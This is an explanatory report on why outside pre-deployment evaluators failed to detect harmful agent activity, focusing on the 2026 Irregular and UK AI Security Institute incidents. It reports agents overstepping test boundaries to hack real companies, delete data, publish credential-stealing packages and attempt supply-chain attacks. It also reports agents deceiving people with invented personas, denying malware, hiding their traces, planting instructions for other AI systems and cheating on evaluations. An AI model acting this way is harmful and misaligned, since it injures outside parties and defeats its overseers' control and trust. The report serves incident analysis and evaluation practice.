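# Why third-party evaluation partners can fail to detect harmful agentic activity during pre-deployment testing

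## What outside evaluators do before a model is released

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is testing by an organisation outside the company that developed it. The developer commissions or permits the tests. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, which examines a model's capabilities and behaviour before release, while the developer can still add protections or hold the model back. Developers also run their own tests. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of other ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

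Outside testing before release is a recent practice. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a small team that later became the non-profit METR tested early versions of it, and did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. METR has since described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release. By 2025, several organisations were dividing up the work. OpenAI's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists five outside testers for its o3 model: the American and British government institutes, METR, the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and strategic deception. In September 2026, the heads of six large AI companies signed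 a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Early evaluators asked a chatbot questions and judged its answers. Many tests now examine agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. What an agent does along the way can matter as much as the result.

### One test from start to finish

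Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know how good it is at breaking into computer networks. It hires a security firm to find out. (The example is invented, as are its numbers.)

The two sides first agree on scope, the question the test should answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do when testers push it hard, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and claims about how models compare under equal conditions. Here the developer wants to know whether the model can get from the public web server of a small haulage company to its customer database, and whether it does so more often than the previous model. The haulage company exists only on the firm's machines. Those machines are the authorisation boundary, the set of systems and actions the evaluator intends to let the agent use,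 whether or not anything enforces the limit. The two sides must also agree on how the test will be run. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it settles such matters with outside testers. The review covers internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and whom to notify when something goes wrong.

The firm then signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company has also given testers selected results of its own evaluations, model versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written-out reasoning. Evaluators' access varies a good deal between arrangements.

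The firm's engineers then build the machines, network and accounts that make up the test environment. They set up a web server, an office computer and a database, plus a fourth machine from which the agent will work. They hide a line of random characters, called the flag, in a file on the database machine. A hacking exercise in which the agent must find a flag is called a capture-the-flag task, and a simulated network built to be attacked, like this one, is called a cyber range. Real scenarios can be much longer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one that tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach a production database. The agent has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, gather information about the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

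The engineers also have to decide whether to allow outbound connections from the test environment to the outside world. Blocking them contains the agent's actions but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) raised this difficulty well before the incidents of 2026. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no internet connection, while Irregular considers controlled access critical for some scenarios.

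The agent can now start work through the harness, a layer of software that passes its commands to the machine and returns the results. It reads its instructions and lists the computers it can reach. It finds that the web server runs an outdated program, exploits a flaw in it, gets a password from a configuration file and uses it to log in to the database. It reads the flag there and submits it. One such attempt is called an evaluation run. A run also ends if the agent gives up or uses up its budget, which testers often count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget can change the result. OpenAI's playbook cites cyber-range tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Whatever the budget, one run is weak evidence,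 so the evaluation firm repeats the task many times.

Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results. In an advanced scenario, the transcript may cover hundreds of turns. Network logs, if kept, are a separate record of which machines exchanged data.

Scoring can be as simple as a program checking whether the agent submitted the right characters. Say the new model finds the flag in 31 of 100 runs and the old one in 12. That is enough to answer the developer's question, but it leaves out most of what the 200 transcripts record. A run in which the agent found the flag but also attacked a stranger's website would get the same score as one in which it stayed on the test range. To find out how the agent reached its result, a person or another program has to examine the transcript, and this can change the result. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 at first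 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, the use of shortcuts that earn a high score without the intended work.

The firm reports to the developer. OpenAI's playbook recommends that a report state the claim being tested, the exact system and harness, the budget, and the checks for reward hacking and other distortions. The developer usually publishes a summary in the system card, the document it releases with a new model, and the evaluator sometimes publishes a separate report. OpenAI reviews and approves such publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Some agreements may also give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the evaluator's published report.

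The last step is the developer's decision on whether to release the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before that decision. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a risky release, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* points out, and one that is too strict can hold back a useful model and erode trust in later warnings.

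### Who does the testing, and who pays

Irregular is a commercial firm that calls itself a "frontier security lab" in its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Its main product is a platform for controlled simulations that test whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks and how well the model resists attackers. It has roughly 45 employees, based in Tel Aviv, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. It has raised about $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. Its founders told Calcalist that the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are paying customers. The UK government is also a client.

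METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that now describes its purpose as studying the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. This is broader than its earlier focus on measuring what agents can do, but METR still tests models before release and lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its recent work. Donations fund most of its work. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it does use significant amounts of free tokens from them. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes payment depend on the results.

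The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and informs ministers and officials as well as developers. The three evaluators are connected through the British government. UK AISI is one of METR's funders, and Irregular has worked with the government on vetting the cyber capabilities of models.

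Irregular has given the most concrete account of the pace of commercial testing. Before a model's release, it typically runs at least thousands of simulations, usually within about 48–72 hours, on the model, a baseline for comparison and often other models. At 5,000 runs in 72 hours, for example, one run would finish every 52 seconds. Nobody reads transcripts that fast, so most of the record has to be checked automatically or go unread. Some tests take longer, and the Times report gives a range of days to weeks, depending on the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, also had a short window. It agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four.

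### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers train publicly released models to refuse some requests. They also add filters and monitoring, including cyber classifiers, which block or flag dangerous hacking requests. Evaluators who test a model's hacking ability often work with some of these protections removed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as "to measure what the underlying model can do". In the haulage company example, if a classifier blocks the agent's first attempt on the web server, the run fails, and the developer learns that the classifier caught that attempt but not what an attacker could do with the same model after getting past the classifier. This is a realistic worry, because when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model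 across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. Developers also need to know what the model can do to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

"Safeguards off" can mean different things. Developers train a "helpful-only" model to answer any request, including harmful ones. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, however, kept their safety training but lacked the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring. UK AISI also had cyber classifiers disabled in its tests.

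Removing filters that would hide a model's abilities from the tester also removes a barrier to the model using those abilities on somebody else's computer. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its incidents, and accepts that testing without them is safe only with proper containment. The test environment alone therefore has to prevent harm that the product's safeguards would normally help prevent.

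### Two meanings of failing to detect

An outside evaluator can fail to detect harmful behaviour in two quite different ways.

In one kind of failure, an agent does harm during the test and nobody notices. Harmful agentic activity means actions by an agent that damage real systems or people, attempt to do so, or go beyond what the evaluator authorised. The best evidence for this failure comes from 2026. Agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes the cases at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one underlying issue. One of Anthropic's cases dated from January and was not discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At UK AISI, agents that had been deliberately given internet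 access targeted real people and organisations over several days before general security monitoring raised an alarm.

A test can go exactly as planned and still give no sign of what the model will do after release, because correct scores can measure something narrower than what people care about. A capture-the-flag score, for example, measures capability but not propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, treats propensity evaluations as a separate type, and OpenAI's playbook leaves open how third parties should assess propensity. Another obstacle is evaluation awareness, in which a model identifies a situation as a test, correctly or not, and may behave differently as a result.

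Evaluators can miss harm that occurs during a test, or they can poorly forecast how the model will behave in the real world, and the two failures have mostly different causes. Unseen harm during a test comes from open network connections, unclear limits, unread logs and monitoring that cannot tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. The share of runs in which the activity occurs also matters. Irregular puts it at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, whereas UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Poor forecasts come from differences between test and real-world conditions, which a perfectly sealed cyber range may even increase.

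The evidence also differs in quality. Investigators of the 2026 incidents had transcripts and could trace particular actions to particular outside systems. Showing that a test predicted behaviour poorly would require comparing its results with the model's behaviour among real users, in settings the test never covered. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalize results much beyond a test's specific settings.

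UK AISI did not notice its agents' actions as they happened, but the transcripts revealed deceptive behaviour more severe than its staff had anticipated, which a score alone would not have shown. In its *Incident Report*, the institute describes finding such behaviour as part of its purpose, though it concedes that it cannot yet say how likely it is outside a test.

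## Test environments wrongly connected to the internet: the Irregular cases

Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests that Irregular had built for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In every published account, the test environment already had internet access, but the people running the tests thought it didn't. Anthropic has released by far the most detail, including a transcript of one run.

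### How a closed test came to be open

Anthropic's runs were capture-the-flag tasks, much like the haulage company example, on networks that Irregular had built around fictional companies. Anthropic's prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access. According to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had left the connection live, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

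The prompt also did not limit where the agent could look. Irregular says that in one scenario the instructions gave the internal addresses where the agent should find its target. Providing those addresses did not put all others off limits. In September, Anthropic confirmed that none of its prompts had specified which systems were in scope.

In most of Anthropic's cases, the agent then could not find the flag on the intended target, or the target stopped responding, so the agent searched more widely. That is normal in a capture-the-flag task, which doesn't require a particular method. On a sealed network, the agent would have found only more of Irregular's machines.

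One scenario also used a fictional company name that matched a little-known real web domain. Irregular's engineers usually check that no real company or website already uses a name they invent, but the check missed this domain. An agent that searched for the fictional company could therefore find a real one.

Each party relied on something it had not verified. Anthropic assumed Irregular's network was sealed and wrote its prompt on that basis. Irregular thought that the company name was fictional and that its isolation controls were working. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a London audience on 3 November 2026 that "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He attributed this to human error and time pressure. The agents' prompt made any machine they could reach look like part of the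 exercise.

Trying to contact an outside address from each machine in the environment before the run would have exposed the open connection. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The check would have had to cover every machine, because the agents got out in different ways and a test of only the agent's own workstation might have missed some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had a direct connection. An internal research model went through its target machines, which had their own internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 used credentials that it found during the task.

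The scenario's domain name needed a separate check shortly before each run, because somebody can register a domain after the engineers have written the scenario. The open internet connection was the more serious error, because a name shared with a real domain does no harm on a sealed network, and three of Anthropic's four incidents did not depend on a shared name.

### What the Claude agents did

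Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose application was live on the public internet.

Within about 150 more actions, the agent had downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It stopped when the site's backend no longer responded. In three other runs of the same test, the agent attacked the same business. Across the four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live production data. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

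The agent described the site and its users as real in its written reasoning, but continued because it took the business to be part of the exercise. It also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

The Mythos 5 incident happened in a single run. In the fictional environment, the agent found a document telling a company's developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package by that name existed, and the agent decided to publish one with hidden code that would collect credentials from any machine that installed it.

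The agent spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. PyPI required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The agent tried to get money to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Its malicious package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to scan them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that vendor's live database. When the session timed out, the agent was preparing another malicious package.

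Early in the run, this agent reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet around it was simulated, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites) and the system clock gave the year as 2026. The certificate authorities were genuine. When the security scanners installed its package, the agent interpreted them as scripted characters in the exercise.

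The internal research model, which Anthropic has not released, lost its target partway through its run because the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone comparing these figures could have seen that a run might outlast its target. The model went looking for the missing machine and reached the public internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over whether what it saw was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

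The agent then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a script for controlling a machine remotely. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and used a command meant to end the run. The command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and the agent tried to give up seven more times.

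It then explored its surroundings, found the same way out as the internal research model and got into a third party's machine. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information before its token budget ran out. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but considers it no more severe. The fault did not lie only in Irregular's environment, since a working exit command might have ended the run before the agent reached the third party's machine.

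### Did the agents think the systems were simulated?

In July Anthropic said the models attacked real systems mainly because they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and so mistakenly believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had written about its beliefs.

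By then, Anthropic had run experiments on the transcripts. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in a run, changed some of the evidence it saw and recorded what it did next. They also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the run.

The results for Mythos 5 are hard to explain as an honest mistake. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the tool outputs from the incident to be signs of a real system, but the agent's reasoning during the incident clearly read them that way in only about 1% of cases. The researchers also replayed the incident with added evidence that the internet was real, placed just before the agent committed to publishing its package. This raised the share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the test environment in about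 45% of replays with or without that evidence. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when given an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, the selective reading of evidence in favour of continuing. It also found recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 in some sense "knew" that the environment was real. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs of a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation. These tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

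The internal research model's mistake was more understandable. It tested its surroundings at length and found mixed signals, such as genuine security certificates but also replies that seemed implausibly fast. However, it also interpreted these signals in a slanted way. A fresh copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the agent had interpreted only 31% that way in its own reasoning. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

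Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the business as real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. Adding a domain record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about two thirds of replays. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint also never described its environment as simulated. It treated the outside machines as part of the exercise and did not question whether it was authorised to attack them.

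Mistaking the real internet for a simulation explains at most two of the four cases. Two models wrote that the internet was fake, but the other two treated anything they could reach as a permitted target. Those two would probably have done the same even if they had been told truthfully whether they had internet access.

Clearer limits might have helped more, and in July Anthropic thought they would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments give some reason for caution. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. These replays began with the model already close to a harmful step, so they do not measure the effect of a clear rule at the outset. Still, one sentence at the start is weak protection over a run that can last 2,000 actions.

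Allowing a model to give up seems more promising. Researchers changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model abandoned the task within four turns.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. Its models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. According to OpenAI, the model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not say which model was involved, when the run took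 place or whose website it was.

OpenAI also says that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. That may be true, but OpenAI's post describes no experiments to support it, and Anthropic made a similar claim in July that it qualified in September.

In an initial statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta did not specify the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) later reported that the test took place in early July, before the model's release, and that the agent accessed information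 on the affected organisation's site and altered its database. It also reported that Meta's security staff reviewed over 10,000 entries in the agent's activity log. The organisation remains unnamed, and these accounts do not explain how the agent chose it or whether a shared name played a part.

Google confirmed in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* describes the incident most clearly. The model had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to get into the real company's service. It also searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to enter more systems.

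Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three instances and Google made sure the companies knew. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it breached. Google did not regard the behaviour as a sign of misalignment. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

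That last argument is weak. Stopping limits the damage and compares well with what Opus 4.7 did, but Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and it got into three companies. NDTV Profit's account does not specify the version of Gemini, the number of runs, or whether Google had noticed anything before Irregular contacted it. Without transcripts, an outsider cannot tell whether Gemini stopped reliably or, like Anthropic's internal model, was lucky.

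On 7 August, six weeks before Google's confirmation, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It has since said that it told all the affected developers in late July.

### One issue or several?

In its August account, Irregular says that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the fourth from yet another challenge within the same environment. If "the problem" means the whole set of break-ins, the two accounts cannot both be right.

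The published details allow a comparison:

| Agent | Way onto the internet | How it arrived at a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct connection | Shared company name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials found during the task | Package published on a public registry |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Through the target machines | Scan of neighbouring machines after its target shut down |
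| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Same route as the internal research model | Search for its unreachable target |
| OpenAI's unnamed model | Misconfiguration, no details | Shared company name |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Misconfiguration, no details | No details |
| Google's Gemini | Access left open, no details | Shared company name, then web searches for that name |

The shared name accounts for the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases and, directly or indirectly, for Google's three, but it cannot account for the other three Anthropic incidents. In all the cases, the test environment had internet access that it should not have had. "One issue" is therefore a fair description of the open environment, but "a single evaluation scenario" fits only the cases that involve the name.

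Irregular's text allows this reading. It says that the company will focus mainly on one incident, the one with the name, and that most of the issues it found came down to internet access controls. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's spokesperson also called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. That phrase is broader, since an environment can contain many scenarios. The two companies are probably using "issue" and "incident" for different things, though Irregular has not published enough to confirm this.

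The open access itself may have been more than one mistake. Claude agents got out by at least three routes. A single missing rule at the edge of the network could explain all of them, but so could separate oversights on separate machines. In November, Lahav said the fix was "actually very straightforward" and that Irregular had made it on "the same day where everything happened", but this does little to show which explanation is right. He presumably meant the day the firm learned of the problem, because the known runs stretch from January to early July. As Bloomberg notes, he has disclosed few technical details, and an 11,000-word post he published in August did not address them.

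The number of victims is uncertain because some of the roughly nine affected organisations listed across the four developers' disclosures may be the same one. Irregular says that different models attacked the domain with the shared name and that the incident involved several of its customers. The site lacked several common security practices and was easy for most leading models to exploit. It seems likely that agents from more than one developer broke into the same business and that each developer reported the case separately.

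### Why one error reached four developers

Developers have good reasons to share a small supplier like Irregular. A realistic cyber range is expensive to build, and few people know how to build one. Reusing a scenario also makes results comparable across models. But any fault in a reused scenario affects every customer. The engineers chose one company name, and agents from several developers then searched for that company.

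Suppose that any test environment has a 1 in 20 chance of a hidden opening to the internet (an invented figure) and that different suppliers' mistakes are independent. If four developers use four suppliers, all four are affected at once in about 1 case in 160,000, compared with 1 case in 20 if they share the same environment. The chance that at least one developer is affected is higher with four suppliers, at about 19%, than with one, at 5%. But when a shared environment has an opening, there is no unaffected developer to compare against.

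If four companies use an environment and none reports a problem, this is also weaker evidence that the environment is sound when all four rely on the supplier's unchecked word that the network is sealed. Each developer sees only its own runs. A strange login on an unknown website might look like a one-off to Anthropic, and OpenAI's engineers would have no way of knowing that it had happened to someone else. Only Irregular could compare cases across customers.

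Sharing a supplier also helped once somebody had found the problem. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. With four unconnected suppliers, customers of the other three would have learned little about their own tests from a discovery at one.

Constantin argues that the incidents show a problem with managing a supplier, because they all came from one misconfigured environment. Four developers independently losing control of four models would instead have been evidence of what the models can do. This explains the containment failure persuasively, and Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network. It explains less about what the agents did once they were outside, because the open connection made their actions possible but not inevitable. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account on a site it knew was real,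 and Mythos 5 worked through a long series of obstacles to publish malicious code.

A supplier's mistake does not relieve the customer of the duty to check. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the adequacy of Meta's own containment, its real-time anomaly detection and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards, even though Meta had blamed Irregular. Anthropic took a similar view of its own role and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

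Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the firm has lost no clients over the incidents and that its client relationships have grown stronger. He gave the interview before Google's case became public.

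## Internet access without clear limits: the UK AI Security Institute case

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking test, whereas at Irregular the connection was a mistake. The Institute wanted the agents to be able to download the tools they needed, but it didn't tell them what else they could use the internet for. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents used it to target real people and organisations.

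### Three boundaries around an agent

In the haulage company example, suppose the engineers let the agent's machine reach the internet so that it can download a scanning program. The agent now has three different boundaries. The network boundary is the traffic the firewall lets through, which here includes every public website. The written scope is the list of permitted and forbidden systems in the prompt. The authorisation boundary is what the engineers intended, which was for the agent to attack the company's machines and use the internet only to get tools.

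Now suppose the agent opens an email account under an invented name. The firewall lets the traffic out, and the prompt doesn't mention email. The engineers would object, though they may never have thought about it. Only the firewall can block the agent. The written scope works if the agent follows it, and the engineers' intentions have no effect unless someone writes them down or builds them into the network.

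According to OpenAI, the agents in UK AISI's test were to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. But UK AISI gave its agents no rule about how to use the internet.

| Boundary | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | UK AISI's test |
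|---|---|---|
| Network | Internet access, by mistake | Internet access, on purpose |
| Prompt | A false statement that there was no internet access, and no list of systems in scope | Systems in and out of scope, but nothing on how to use the internet |
| Evaluator's intention | Attacks on the simulated network only | Attacks on the simulated network only, with the internet for downloading tools |

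Even in hindsight, the limits the institute intended are hard to state precisely. According to OpenAI, the agents had no authority to interact with systems outside the range's network. Taken literally, this would forbid downloading a tool, which was the reason for opening the connection. The institute presumably meant that agents could download software from the internet but not use the connection to attack systems, deceive people or sign up for services.

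The prompt did not include a rule on permitted internet use, and the network did not enforce one. Blocking particular websites would have been a crude substitute. GitHub, for example, where programmers share and review code, is a common source of hacking tools, and the worst of the July activity also took place there. A connection to GitHub could be an ordinary download or the start of an attack, and without a rule nobody had an agreed way to tell them apart.

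Open internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### What happened in the 122 runs

The exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs across the two. Mythos 5 made 43 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, and the other five models made 44. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

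Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), with the percentages calculated here from UK AISI's counts. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often the model would overstep again. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also affected one another, because agents left accounts and other material on the public internet that later agents found. In its one bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed, so the run might have gone differently in isolation.

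The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. If their 44 runs were split about equally, each model had around nine. A model that overstepped as often as Mythos 5 would still have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

The most serious behaviour was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. A Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers or staff who decide which changes to accept, and invented people to vouch for its code. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a diagram from UK AISI's technical report that covers about 34 hours of this activity. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. It also edited its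 earlier activity to make it look harmless.

As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It also left hidden instructions where it expected other automated AI systems to read and follow them.

In the fourth behaviour, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents reused them. An evaluator who treats each run as a separate attempt would not expect this, and anyone reading one transcript at a time could easily miss where an agent's starting material came from.

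GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were more limited. Besides reusing the token, it registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone's system contacted it. UK AISI counted these actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range.

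UK AISI has found no real-world harm as a result. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. According to the diagram, the agent briefly had access to that environment. The institute accepts that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent in those cases.

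### Which of the proposed causes fit

UK AISI concludes that the agents did all this to solve the challenge they had been set. It also names four contributing causes: the agents' persistence, prompts that made some tasks look impossible within scope, the open internet connection, and the lack of instructions on using it. The prompts probably don't explain every case, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

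The faulty prompts cannot explain all of the overstepping, because some agents with the right instructions also overstepped. In a number of runs, UK AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the intended scope and could only give up or go outside it. This plausibly made overstepping more common, and UK AISI says there is good reason to think near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. Measuring the effect would require comparing the rates of overstepping with and without the faulty prompts, but the institute's incident post gives only "a number of runs" and "some runs".

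Difficulty remains a plausible cause even where the prompt was correct, because an agent can fail to find a solution that exists. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 looked beyond its intended target only after a long series of failed attacks on it. After that many failed attempts, an agent may be unable to tell a very hard task from an impossible one.

As at Irregular, open internet access made the attacks possible but doesn't explain why the agents attacked. They had access throughout the exercise, and investigators found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, UK AISI's technical report lists the disabled cyber classifiers among five possible contributing factors. The classifiers might have blocked the attacks, but disabling them gave the agents no reason to attack.

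Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. That configuration did make attacks possible, but it would have been hard to predict from the configuration alone that an agent would invent people to defend its code and then try to hide what it had done. UK AISI had not expected this behaviour.

The missing instructions fit the finding better, because even an agent with a solvable task had no rule against using the internet to deceive people. UK AISI says it omitted the instructions because it had not been clear that models needed them after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend.

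On 21 July, four days before the runs began, the institute reported that every model it had tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. It defined cheating as reaching the goal through a step that was out of scope or expressly forbidden by the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Because models sometimes broke explicit rules, the institute had reason to doubt that they would stay within limits it had left unstated. The results did not predict the incident, however, since deceiving a stranger is far more serious than cheating on a test.

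Persistence also fits the finding, but almost any overstepping could be attributed to persistence after the fact. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. The name describes the pattern well but doesn't explain why one agent behaves this way and another doesn't.

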